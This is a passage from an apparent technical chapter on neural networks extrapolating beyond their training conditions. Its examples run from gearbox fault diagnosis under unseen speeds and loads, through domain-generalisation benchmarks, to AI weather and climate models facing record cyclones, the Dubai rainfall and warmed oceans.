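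A network may also learn an easier way to use the history than inferring the condition. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot policy that receives its own recent observations and actions, and warns that such a policy can learn simply to copy its last actions. Copying works while a movement continues smoothly but fails when the recent history is ambiguous or unusual.

Finally, a condition outside the trained range can also produce histories unlike any in the training data. A ten-metre pendulum swings more slowly than any the encoder was trained on, so the encoder has to extrapolate to produce the policy's input. If its estimate stays within the trained range, the policy will receive an input it can handle, but that input may describe a shorter pendulum.

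## Making data from different conditions look alike

Engineers can try to remove the operating condition's influence rather than tell the network what the condition is. A broken tooth would then look the same at 1500 rpm as at 2000 rpm, and the network would need neither a speed sensor nor an estimate of the speed. The two main methods are training the network to favour features that do not depend on the condition and using physical laws to rescale the data before the network receives them.

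### A bound on the error in a new condition

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a theorem that explains both the appeal of this approach and its main risk. For any classifier h,

e_new(h) ≤ e_old(h) + D + J

Here e_old(h) is the classifier's error rate in the condition that supplied the labelled training data, and e_new(h) is its error rate in the new condition. D is a distance between the inputs of the two conditions, defined as the largest difference in how often any two classifiers from the chosen family disagree in one condition and in the other. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of windows at 1500 rpm and 30% at 2000 rpm, D is at least 0.25. J, the best joint error, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single classifier in the family can reach.

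Ordinary training reduces a network's error on the conditions it was trained on. Alignment methods reduce the difference between conditions by making their features follow similar distributions. But alignment can also raise the lowest combined error that any single model could achieve on the old and new conditions using those features, and nobody can measure that error without labels from the new condition.

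This happens in the earlier example of a fault that weakens the vibration at a new speed. Healthy and faulty gearboxes average 2 and 6 at the old speed, but 7 and 3 at the new one. Subtracting 1 from every recording at the new speed makes the two distributions match, so D falls to zero. But a classifier that is always right at the old speed is then always wrong at the new one. J is 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

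Alignment also causes errors when faults are more common in one condition than in the other. In Han and colleagues' laboratory data, 75% of the samples were faulty, while the share in a working plant might be 1%. If the features have the same distribution in both places, a classifier must flag the same share of samples in both. A classifier that is perfect in the laboratory would flag 75% of samples in the plant when only 1% are faulty, so at least 74% of its diagnoses there would be wrong.

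In domain generalisation, no data from the new condition are available during training, so the methods align data across the training conditions and rely on the new condition being similar to those conditions.

### Training objectives

Adversarial alignment trains a network against a classifier that tries to recognise the condition. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Replay-guided Test-time Adaptation for Fault Diagnosis Under Unseen Operating Conditions*, used it to diagnose an electric motor from recordings at two loads:

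1. A feature extractor turns each window of sensor readings into 128 numbers.
2. From these numbers, one classifier predicts the fault and another predicts the load.
3. Training adjusts each classifier to reduce its own error.
4. Training adjusts the feature extractor to reduce the fault classifier's error and increase the load classifier's error. It does this by reversing the sign of the load classifier's gradient, the signal that indicates how to change the weights.

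The feature extractor and the fault classifier minimise the following quantity, while the load classifier maximises it:

L_fault − k · L_condition

L_fault and L_condition are the losses of the fault and condition classifiers, and k sets the strength of the alignment. Wang and colleagues raised k gradually from 0 to 1. Other methods align features without a second classifier. CORAL, for example, matches the features' means and covariances across conditions.

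Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has a weaker requirement. The features may have different distributions in different conditions, but the same classifier must be the best one for all of them. With φ for the features, h for the classifier and R_c for the average loss in condition c, IRM looks for the φ and h that minimise

Σ R_c(h, φ), provided that h minimises R_c(h, φ) for every training condition c

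Suppose wear is twice the first feature at every speed, apart from some noise. It also equals the second feature at 1500 rpm and three times the second feature at 2000 rpm. A weight of 2 on the second feature is a compromise, because the loss at 1500 rpm would fall if the weight moved towards 1, and the loss at 2000 rpm would fall if it moved towards 3. IRM therefore rejects the second feature, whereas ordinary training might use it to reduce the effect of the noise. Solving the exact problem is hard, so the usual version adds a penalty to the loss:

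Σ ( R_c + k · ‖∇R_c‖² )

The gradient ∇R_c measures how much a small change in the classifier would alter the loss in condition c. It is zero when the classifier is the best one for that condition.

Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG) imitates a change of condition during training. Han and colleagues used it for their gearbox network, which trained at 1500 and 2000 rpm. In each step, one condition (A) serves for practice and the other (B) as a test. The objective is

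L_A(θ) + γ · L_B(θ − α∇L_A(θ))

Here θ stands for the weights, α is the size of a trial step and γ is the importance of the test. The second term is the loss at B after a trial step that used only data from A. For a small α, the objective is approximately

L_A + γ · L_B − αγ · (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

The last term rewards weights at which a change that helps in one condition also helps in the other.

Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can hide a large error in some conditions. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a model that has an error of 0.3 in every condition with one that has an error of 0 in half the conditions and 0.5 in the rest. Ordinary training favours the second model because its average error is only 0.25. Group distributionally robust optimisation counters this by giving more weight to conditions with larger errors.

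### Comparison with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared eight such methods with ordinary training on the pooled data. The researchers built DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets, each with several domains. They withheld one domain at a time, tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

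A practitioner also has to choose among the 20 settings without labelled data from the withheld domain. The table shows average accuracy for three ways of choosing. The last uses data from the withheld domain, so it is not available in practice.

| Method | Chosen on held-out data from the training domains | Chosen by leaving out one training domain at a time | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
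| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| Adversarial alignment | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on four datasets. They credit a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, such as random crops and changes of colour. Augmentation also removes unwanted features, so their ordinary training already pushed the network somewhat towards invariance.

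IRM had a large advantage on one dataset, coloured digits in which the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training scored 52.0%. IRM could find a better solution, but the settings that led to it could not be identified from the training domains' data.

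The results may be weak because the extra penalties interfere with learning the task. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that minimising the error and a penalty together can raise the training error, which hurts accuracy in both old and new domains. It proposes minimising the penalty only among models whose training error is already as low as possible.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that in most benchmarks, one classifier can do well in every domain, because a dog is labelled "dog" in both photographs and paintings. Training on all the domains together can then approach that classifier without any special method. This explains why knowing which domain an image comes from adds little, though pooled training may still fail to find the right features for a new style.

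Later comparisons still favour ordinary training over the older methods. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) calls tuned ordinary training a robust baseline and reports that IRM does poorly on real images. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), which kept the feature extractor frozen, IRM and ordinary training both scored 62.2% on PACS, the dataset of objects in four image styles, and differed by less than half a point on two other datasets.

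Newer methods report gains of a few points, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists 83.8% on PACS for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM, 86.0% for its own method and 87.3% for the best competing method. The original DomainBed study reached 85.7% with ordinary training, and using that figure as the baseline reduces the new method's advantage from 2.2 points to 0.3.

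### Machines at unseen speeds and loads

Changing a machine's speed alters its signals more than changing an image's style alters the shape of a dog, so alignment might help more in fault diagnosis than in image recognition. In Han and colleagues' gearbox test, retraining the classifier on the frozen MLDG features raised accuracy on broken teeth from 80% to 95% under changing speed. Under changing load, accuracy was 100% with and without retraining.

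The new classifier had 100 hidden units with fixed random weights, and a single equation gave its output weights. Han and colleagues suspect that the original classifier had come to rely on details of the two training speeds. The features still depended on the condition, since the training samples separated by speed as well as by fault in a two-dimensional plot. The study did not include the same network with ordinary training, so it does not show how much MLDG contributed.

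Xia, Huang and colleagues tested larger speed changes in *Multi-modal cross-domain mixed fusion model with dual disentanglement for fault diagnosis*. They recorded vibration, current and sound from eight motors, one healthy and seven with different faults. Their baseline joins the features from the three kinds of signal. Their full method also blends recordings of the same fault from different speeds, and separates features common to all speeds from those specific to each.

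| Test condition | Training conditions | Baseline | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 rpm | 1800, 2400 and 2700 rpm | 37.0% | 57.0% |
| 1800 rpm | 1200, 2400 and 2700 rpm | 68.1% | 82.8% |
| 2400 rpm | 1200, 1800 and 2700 rpm | 83.0% | 96.2% |
| 2700 rpm | 1200, 1800 and 2400 rpm | 51.2% | 80.4% |
| Speed moving between 1200 and 2400 rpm | 1200, 1800 and 2400 rpm | 78.5–80.0% | 92.8–93.0% |
| Load moving between 0 and 100% at 1800 rpm | The same three speeds at full load | 98.5% | 99.97% |

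Both versions did worst at the two speeds outside the trained range. At 1200 rpm, the full method diagnosed 97% of the windows from the motor with broken rotor bars as healthy. In a plant, this error would be more serious than one would expect from the average of 57%. The test was also easier than a real deployment, because the training and test data came from the same eight motors.

Average accuracy over all the tests fell from 88.3% to 82.3% without blending, but only to 86.3% without separating common and speed-specific features. Blending adds variety to the training data, and the final classifier receives both kinds of features, so most of the improvement did not come from removing the condition.

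The near-perfect results under changing load do not hold for every machine. In *Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on gearbox data at loads up to 15 Nm and tested them at 20, 15 and 5 Nm, all at 1000 rpm. A comparison network without alignment misdiagnosed about 26% of the data windows from the 20 Nm part of the test, when the gearbox was still healthy. At 5 Nm, well inside the trained range, its error was between 0 and 6%, depending on the fault.

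An ordinary network averaged 77.9% across all three loads. Adversarial alignment that treated the load as three categories raised this to 86.2%, and a version that predicted the torque as a continuous number reached 86.8%. These gains are much larger than any method's gain over ordinary training on DomainBed, averaged over all seven datasets, but they come from one small network on one rig.

Liu and colleagues then let the network update itself on unlabelled data during use, which raised the score to 91.8%. A frozen copy of the network labels each new window, and a second copy trains on the windows whose labels seem reliable. The method judges reliability partly from the frozen copy's estimate of the load. A diagnosis is more likely to be wrong if this estimate differs sharply from those for the previous 50 windows. The alignment had therefore left some information about the load, which helped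 to identify unreliable labels.

Self-updating can also sharply reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained their motor network at loads of 15 and 40 Nm, then tested it at 20 and 30 Nm and again at the trained loads. With adversarial alignment alone, accuracy fell to 87.1% in one of the tests at 30 Nm. When the network updated itself using only recent windows, its accuracy on one kind of fault dropped to between 43% and 53%. Mixing in stored recordings from the original training data prevented this drop.

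*A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares its own model with an earlier benchmark's results for bearings. Averaged over the unseen conditions, ordinary training scored 71.2% and the best alignment method, a version of CORAL, scored 72.2%. Scores differed greatly between new loads and new speeds. Ordinary training scored 98.7% at a familiar speed and a new load, but 32.5% at 900 rpm after training at 1500 rpm, about what guessing among three states would give. CORAL reached 39.5% in the same speed test.

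Zou and colleagues' model scored 64.9% at 900 rpm and 82.8% on average. It builds on a language model and receives the vibration, the speed, the load and the bearing's dimensions. One part of its training is meant to remove information about the operating condition from the features. The model was also trained on nine other bearing datasets, so the comparison does not show which of these differences helped.

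Some of the paper's results do not fit its conclusion that the model works well between trained conditions and poorly beyond them. On a dataset with ten speeds from 20 to 80 turns per second, the model scored 87.8% at the lowest speed, which was outside the trained range. It scored only 56.8% at 40 turns per second and 62.9% at 65, although both were between trained speeds.

New machines were harder still. When the researchers withheld a whole dataset from training, accuracy on it was below 50% for nine of the ten datasets. A few labelled samples sometimes helped a great deal. On one machine, five samples per fault in each of up to three conditions raised accuracy from 20.3% to 95.6%.

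### Rescaling by the laws of the machine

Engineers already know much about how speed affects a gear's vibration, so the network doesn't have to learn it. A gear with 20 teeth meshes 20 times per revolution. At 1500 rpm the shaft turns 25 times a second, so the teeth mesh at 500 Hz. At 2000 rpm they mesh at 667 Hz. The frequency is 20 at both speeds when measured in cycles per revolution, a unit called the order.

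Order tracking converts a recording to this unit:

1. A sensor records the angle of the shaft along with the vibration.
2. A program interpolates the vibration at equal steps of angle instead of equal steps of time.
3. A Fourier transform of the result gives the strength of the vibration at each order.

A vibration sensor that takes 12,800 readings a second, as on Han and colleagues' rig, records 512 readings per revolution at 1500 rpm and 384 at 2000 rpm. After both recordings are converted to, say, 256 readings per revolution, the main peak is at order 20 (20 cycles per revolution) in each, and the side peaks that indicate a fault are at orders 19 and 21. *Multi-Condition Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes versions of this conversion that estimate the speed from the vibration itself when there is no angle sensor.

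The conversion is incomplete because some frequencies do not depend on speed. The housing of a gearbox has resonances, frequencies at which it vibrates especially strongly, and these are set by its stiffness and mass. If the housing has a resonance at 1000 Hz, order tracking keeps the gear's peak in place but moves the resonance:

| Speed | Gear meshing | Housing resonance |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 rpm | 500 Hz, order 20 | 1000 Hz, order 40 |
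| 2000 rpm | 667 Hz, order 20 | 1000 Hz, order 30 |
| 3000 rpm | 1000 Hz, order 20 | 1000 Hz, order 20 |

At 3000 rpm the tooth-meshing frequency coincides with a resonance of the housing, which amplifies the vibration from the teeth. The peak is still at order 20, but it may be many times stronger than at 1500 or 2000 rpm. A network trained at those two speeds could mistake a healthy gearbox for a faulty one.

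Engineers can also rescale the strength of a signal. In units where the force from an unbalanced shaft equals the square of its speed c, dividing the force by c² gives 1 at every speed. A network that learns this ratio at speeds up to c = 2 can correctly predict the force at c = 4 if engineers multiply its output by c². If a second force equal to c also acts, the total is c² + c and the ratio is 1 + 1/c. From c = 2 to c = 4, the total rises from 6 to 20, while the ratio falls only from 1.5 to 1.25. Dividing by a law that describes only part of the force can therefore still leave the network much less to extrapolate.

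### Inputs that keep their range in a warmer climate

Climate researchers have used the same idea for networks that predict the effects of clouds and air movements too small for a climate model to calculate directly. In a warmer climate, such a network receives temperatures and amounts of water vapour beyond those in its training data. Near the surface, a kilogram of air can hold about 22 grams of water vapour at 27 °C and about 28 grams at 31 °C. Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the most the air can hold, stays mostly between 0 and 100% in both climates.

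Tom Beucler and co-authors used this fact in a method they call climate-invariant machine learning. In the networks' inputs, they replaced the amount of water vapour with relative humidity, and temperature with a measure of how buoyant air from near the surface would be if it rose. In tests with three atmospheric models, networks with raw inputs extrapolated poorly to unfamiliar climates, while networks with rescaled inputs stayed accurate across a wide range of them. The tests were offline, so the networks' errors could not feed back into the simulated weather.

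The rescaling relies on physical relationships that should also hold in climates absent from the training data. A learned alignment lacks this support because it only makes the training conditions resemble one another. However, relative humidity alone does not determine how much water the air contains. At 80% relative humidity, a kilogram of air holds about 18 grams at 27 °C and 23 grams at 31 °C, and the extra water can fall as rain. If the output depends on that amount, researchers have to supply it through another input or rescale the output as well.

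### When the condition is part of the answer

Engineers could remove much of the effect of load by dividing each vibration window by its overall strength. But if a fault makes the vibration stronger at all frequencies, this also removes that sign of the fault. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites a similar argument that aggressively aligning learned features often discards information that distinguishes the classes.

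Zhu and colleagues calculated how much accuracy a classifier loses by ignoring the operating condition. Suppose half of all windows with medium vibration come from low load, where 90% indicate a fault, and half from high load, where 20% do. Over both loads, 55% indicate a fault, so the best classifier that isn't given the load calls every window faulty and is wrong 45% of the time. A classifier given the load calls the low-load windows faulty and the high-load windows healthy, so it is wrong 10% of the time at low load and 20% at high load, or 15% on average.

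In general, let the margin be the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely classes when the condition is known. Zhu and colleagues proved that

average margin where the classifiers disagree ≤ extra error ≤ share of cases where they disagree

The average on the left is over all cases, and those where the classifiers agree contribute zero. In the example, they disagree on the half of the windows that come from high load, where the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The lower limit is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which equals the actual difference between 45% and 15%. The upper limit is 0.5. Ignoring the condition does no harm if the best classifier is the same in every condition, and it does the most harm where the best answers differ and are nearly certain.

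When conditions differ this much, engineers can train a separate model for each. In a 2024 survey, Han, Liu and colleagues recommend separate models when there are few conditions, all known and with plenty of data, and a single shared model when conditions are similar or unknown. If a plant starts running its gearbox at a new speed, such as 3000 rpm, it has no separate model for that speed.

Engineers can also rescale the data to remove the effects they understand, and give the network the operating condition as an input so that it can learn the rest. For example, a network given the order spectrum and the speed could learn that a strong peak at order 20 is normal near 3000 rpm. It would need recordings from near that speed, unless the engineers measured the housing's resonance separately and corrected for it.

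## Weather and climate models as tests of extrapolation

Weather and climate researchers have a detailed record of the whole atmosphere over several decades. They can remove one kind of event from it, train a network on the rest, and test the network on real events of that kind. They can't create a stronger hurricane or a warmer ocean to observe, the way a plant can usually run its gearbox at 3000 rpm for an hour to measure its vibration, but they have physics-based models that can simulate conditions outside the record.

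Most of them use the same record, ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It is a reanalysis, which combines past observations with a physics-based weather model to reconstruct the atmosphere everywhere, including places without instruments. A network learns to forecast from it as follows:

1. The training program takes the state of the atmosphere at one time, x(t), which includes winds, temperatures, humidity and pressure on a global grid.
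2. The network M predicts the state six hours later from x(t) and its weights θ, so that x(t + 6 h) = M(x(t), θ).
3. The program compares the prediction with ERA5 and adjusts the weights.
4. In use, the network receives its own output as its next input. Twenty steps make a five-day forecast.

FourCastNet, an early network of this kind, predicts 20 variables at about a million grid points. Once trained, these networks run tens of thousands of times faster than physics-based models.

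### Training without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether FourCastNet could forecast the strongest tropical cyclones after training only on weaker ones. The full training set has about 54,000 snapshots of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2015. Because stronger storms have lower air pressure at sea level, the team removed every snapshot in which that pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This took out a quarter of the snapshots, including nearly all those with a Category 3, 4 or 5 cyclone, the top three levels of the hurricane scale.

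Each snapshot covers the whole globe, so removing the strong cyclones also removed a lot of ordinary weather. As a control, the researchers made another training set of the same size and seasonal mix by removing snapshots at random but keeping every strong cyclone. For two more sets, they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin. They trained five networks on each set from different random starting weights, 25 networks in all.

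The researchers tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, which they treated as Category 5 because their pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They ran all five networks on each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, making 5,100 forecasts for each of the first three training sets in the table.

| Training set | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
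| Complete | Close to the true intensity, but somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed at random, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed everywhere | Stalled near 980 hPa or weakened |
| Strong cyclones removed from the western Pacific | Pacific storms intensified, but usually less than with the complete set |
| Strong cyclones removed from the North Atlantic | Atlantic storms intensified, but less than with the complete set |

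In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The networks with strong cyclones in their training data forecast this about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, then slowly strengthening, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster using these networks would have received a plausible prediction of a Category 3 storm, with no sign that it was wrong.

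The stall near the training limit also appeared across all 20 storms. When forecasts began a day before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong cyclones followed the storm fairly well for the first day. Then the predicted intensification slowed sharply, and the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When forecasts began a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the intensities in their training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulated atmosphere had become unstable.

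The usual scores did not reveal any of this. The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. They also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, because a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare.

The reduced training set still included pressures below 988 hPa, because the researchers had left in storms outside the tropics, which often reach them. A tropical storm with such a low pressure therefore combined a familiar pressure and a familiar region in a new way, but the network still failed. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different physics of the two kinds of storm. Heat from condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its winds strengthen steadily as the pressure falls. Storms outside the tropics draw on contrasts between warm and cold air, and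 can have low pressure with weak winds.

A strong cyclone in the Atlantic was also an unseen combination for networks whose training data included strong cyclones only from other basins. These networks did much better, forecasting intensification for every tested storm in the missing basin, with many forecast pressures well below 970 hPa. In the western Pacific, they matched the networks with complete training data on 3 of 13 storms. That basin accounts for about half of the snapshots removed in the main experiment, so excluding it also left far fewer strong cyclones to learn from. Unseen combinations were easier to forecast when the same physical process had produced similar events elsewhere.

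The researchers also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed gradient-wind balance, a law that relates wind to pressure in a cyclone:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the wind around it, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a measure of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. With a wind of 50 metres per second at 50 km from the centre, the surface must rise by about 5 metres per kilometre.

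The storms in ERA5 fit this law, but the forecast storms did not fit it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones. Breaking the law therefore doesn't explain why only the networks trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast intense storms, and adding the law to the training objective might not fix that failure.

Sun and colleagues expect other weather networks to have the same limit because they learn in a similar way, but this experiment covers only FourCastNet and one type of event. FourCastNet takes much less computation to train than its successors, but each of the 25 FourCastNet networks still took about a week on four graphics processors.

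### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. According to ERA5, an average of 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a 100 km square around the city. The highest 12-hour total for that area in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how three neural networks forecast this storm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both predicted a peak above 50 mm. GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead, but 44 mm one day ahead.

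The study considers two explanations for the successful forecasts. In extrapolation, the network learns a pattern from weaker storms around Dubai and extends it to a stronger one. In translocation, the network learns from storms of similar or greater strength in other regions and applies what it learned to Dubai.

Translocation, or applying what was learned from one region to another, was at least possible. The Dubai storm was an extratropical cyclone, the kind that draws on contrasts between warm and cold air. The training data contained many such storms elsewhere in the northern hemisphere with as much rain or more, up to 126 mm in 12 hours. Around Dubai, the wind from the south and the humidity had each reached similar levels before, but never at the same time. The training data did include this combination in other regions.

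To test the explanations, the researchers capped rainfall at 30 mm in 12 hours for the similar storms outside the Dubai area, then continued training GraphCast on the altered data. They left the data for Dubai unchanged, so a network that relied on local storms should have made the same forecast as before. Instead, its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. GraphCast still predicted the right winds and pressures, and its average accuracy over 72 other forecasts hardly changed.

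This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on what it had learned from other places, but weaker evidence that GraphCast could not have extrapolated. The altered data showed very moist, powerful storms producing no more than 30 mm of rain, which would teach a network that rainfall does not exceed that limit. Even a network that could extrapolate from weaker storms might learn the same limit. Removing the strong storms and retraining from scratch, as in the cyclone experiment, would avoid this problem, but the researchers judged that it would take too much computation for GraphCast.

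GraphCast underestimated the five wettest storms of this type in 2020–2023. Each produced at least about 90 mm of rain in 12 hours, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a storm with 126 mm. Its forecast for Dubai was in the same range. GraphCast may therefore have got Dubai roughly right because the storm was extreme for Dubai but not for the hemisphere, and it would probably have underestimated a storm twice as wet.

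Such underestimates have causes besides rarity. Rain falls in small, intense patches, and spectral bias makes networks slow to learn fine detail. A patch predicted slightly in the wrong place also counts as two errors, one where the rain was predicted and one where it fell, so training favours smoother, weaker forecasts. FuXi's forecasts lost more detail the further ahead they reached. Sun and colleagues think this loss of detail is the main reason its five-day forecast for Dubai was low, since its one-day forecast was well above the local record.

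### Better tracks and weaker storms

Two results from 2026 seem to conflict. In April, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than AI models did (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*). In October, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues found that leading networks predicted the positions of tropical cyclones better than ECMWF's physics-based system did (*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*).

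Chalumeau and colleagues tested forecasts of 178 cyclones. They compared ensembles, which are sets of about 50 forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. For each storm, they turned the predicted positions into a map of probability density and checked the density at the storm's true position. For the 2025 season, Google DeepMind's FGN did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data for this comparison. GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, did better on 78%. For 2021–2023, an older version of GenCast did better on 68% of 106 storms and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 on 58%.

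The networks did less well on intensity. In the 2025 tests, FGN and GenCast generally predicted peak winds that were too weak, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. Lower pressure went with stronger wind in the networks' storms almost as reliably as in the reference data (rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, compared with −0.88). But rank correlation depends only on the order of the storms, so it could stay the same even if every storm were too weak.

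The two results are compatible partly because they concern different quantities. A cyclone can follow an ordinary path while reaching a record intensity. The networks that Sun and colleagues trained without strong cyclones predicted tracks well but got intensities badly wrong in the same forecasts.

The samples also differ. Chalumeau and colleagues included every cyclone that reached hurricane strength, and most of these resemble storms in the training data. A test of record-breaking events selects the cases most likely to lie outside that data. Suppose a network has an average error of 8 on ordinary storms and 20 on record-breaking ones, while a physics-based model has errors of 10 and 12. If 5% of storms break records, the network's overall error is 8.6, lower than the physics-based model's 10.1, even though the network is much less accurate on record-breaking storms.

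The networks may forecast winds that are too weak partly because of their training data, rather than entirely because they fail to extrapolate. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. FGN and GenCast were trained first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's more detailed operational data, but their storm intensities remained closer to ERA5's. Better training data might therefore improve the wind forecasts without making the networks better at extrapolation.

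### Oceans warmed by 2 and 4 degrees

Climate emulators also predict the atmosphere, but over decades. They are meant to reproduce averages, trends and extremes under given conditions, and are no use for predicting the weather on a particular day in 2050. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports results for eight models from six groups in the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP), which compares such emulators. The models learned from ERA5 data for 1979–2014, then simulated 1979–2024 using sea surface temperatures, sea ice and the seasonal cycle of sunlight as inputs.

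Most of the models matched the average historical climate more closely than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model that was not trained on ERA5. The project then repeated the simulations with every sea surface temperature raised by 2°C, and again with a 4°C increase. No observations exist for such a world, but physics-based models consistently predict that the land would warm more than the ocean.

| Model | Air temperature over land after the oceans warm | Sea temperature supplied at land points |
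|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Rises more than over the ocean | None; the model merges in its own land values |
| DLESyM | Rises more than over the ocean | Interpolated from the ocean, and also raised |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Rises, but without the extra warming | A fixed value, not raised |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Falls | None; the model merges in its own land values |
| cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | Falls | A fixed value, not raised |

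The eighth model, NeuralGCM, is a lower-resolution version of NeuralGCM-HRD. The three models that cooled the land also warmed the air over the oceans too little.

The last column of the table lists a possible cause. Sea surface temperature doesn't exist at land points, so the developers had to fill in a value there. If that value stays fixed while the oceans warm, the network receives a contrast between land and sea that was absent from its training data. DLESyM avoided this problem because its inputs over land also rose by 2 or 4 K. But the filling method doesn't explain all the results. The ArchesWeather models received a fixed value and still simulated warmer land, while ACE2.1-ERA5 had no gap to fill and simulated cooler land.

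A uniform rise of 4 K is also a mixed test, as defined in the gearbox table. It warms 15 °C water to 19 °C, which is common elsewhere in the training data, but it also warms 30 °C water to 34 °C, which the open ocean hardly ever reaches. Much of the warmed ocean therefore has familiar local temperatures in an unfamiliar global pattern. A model that had learned purely local rules could use translocation for much of the ocean but would have to extrapolate over the warmest seas.

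### Carbon dioxide as a clock

AIMIP did not allow carbon dioxide as an input, although it is a major cause of the warming, because networks can infer the year from its steady rise. For example, the concentration was about 365 parts per million only around 1997 and 1998, when there was a major El Niño (a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific). A network could learn to produce El Niño weather whenever it receives that value, which would improve its score on the training years but be useless for any others.

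Withholding carbon dioxide creates another problem, because the oceans warmed over the same period. Suppose land warming is 0.6·s + 0.3·k, where s is the warming of the oceans and k stands for carbon dioxide and other direct influences. Both have risen together from 0 to 1. Several rules then fit the record perfectly:

| Learned rule | Land warming in the record | Land warming if only the oceans warm |
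|---|---|---|
| 0.6·s + 0.3·k (true) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.9·k | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.9·s | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A model might learn the second rule if carbon dioxide concentration is one of its inputs, but otherwise it can only learn something like the third.

Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, found evidence for the second rule in ACE2-ERA5, a version of ACE2 that receives carbon dioxide as an input. When they ran it with observed ocean temperatures, it reproduced the warming over land if carbon dioxide rose, but showed no land warming if carbon dioxide was held constant. In physics-based models, however, most of the warming comes from the oceans. These models produced 0.90 K of warming over 34 years with all influences included, and 0.60 K when only the oceans and sea ice changed.

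ACE2-ERA5's training data did not include warm oceans with constant carbon dioxide. Its accuracy on the historical record did not indicate how it would respond to that combination, just as recordings of slow, light running and fast, heavy running cannot separate the effects of speed and load. ACE2.1-ERA5, the version trained without carbon dioxide for AIMIP, had to rely on the oceans, but it also did not learn the third rule well and produced very little warming over land.

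Baxter and colleagues compared trends in land temperature from 1981 to 2014 across many simulations. ERA5 shows a rise of 0.96 K. The middle 90% of the physics-based simulations ranged from 0.63 to 1.06 K, while those from AIMIP's emulators ranged from −0.28 to 1.18 K. Most of these years were in the training data, so some emulators failed to reproduce a trend they had been trained on. Training rewards accuracy over steps of hours to a month, and a warming of about 0.03 K a year has almost no effect over such short steps.

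Withholding carbon dioxide left other clues to the date in the inputs. The wind high above the equator changes direction about every 14 months, in a cycle that ocean temperatures do not control. None of AIMIP's models received inputs that should reveal the timing of this cycle. Yet from 1980 to 2014, cBottle-1.3's winds had a correlation of 0.98 with ERA5. From 2015 to 2024, after its training data ended, the correlation was −0.1. The model produces each snapshot without using the previous one, so it cannot have simulated the cycle. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it had learned to identify the training years from their ocean temperature patterns and reproduce the winds from those years.

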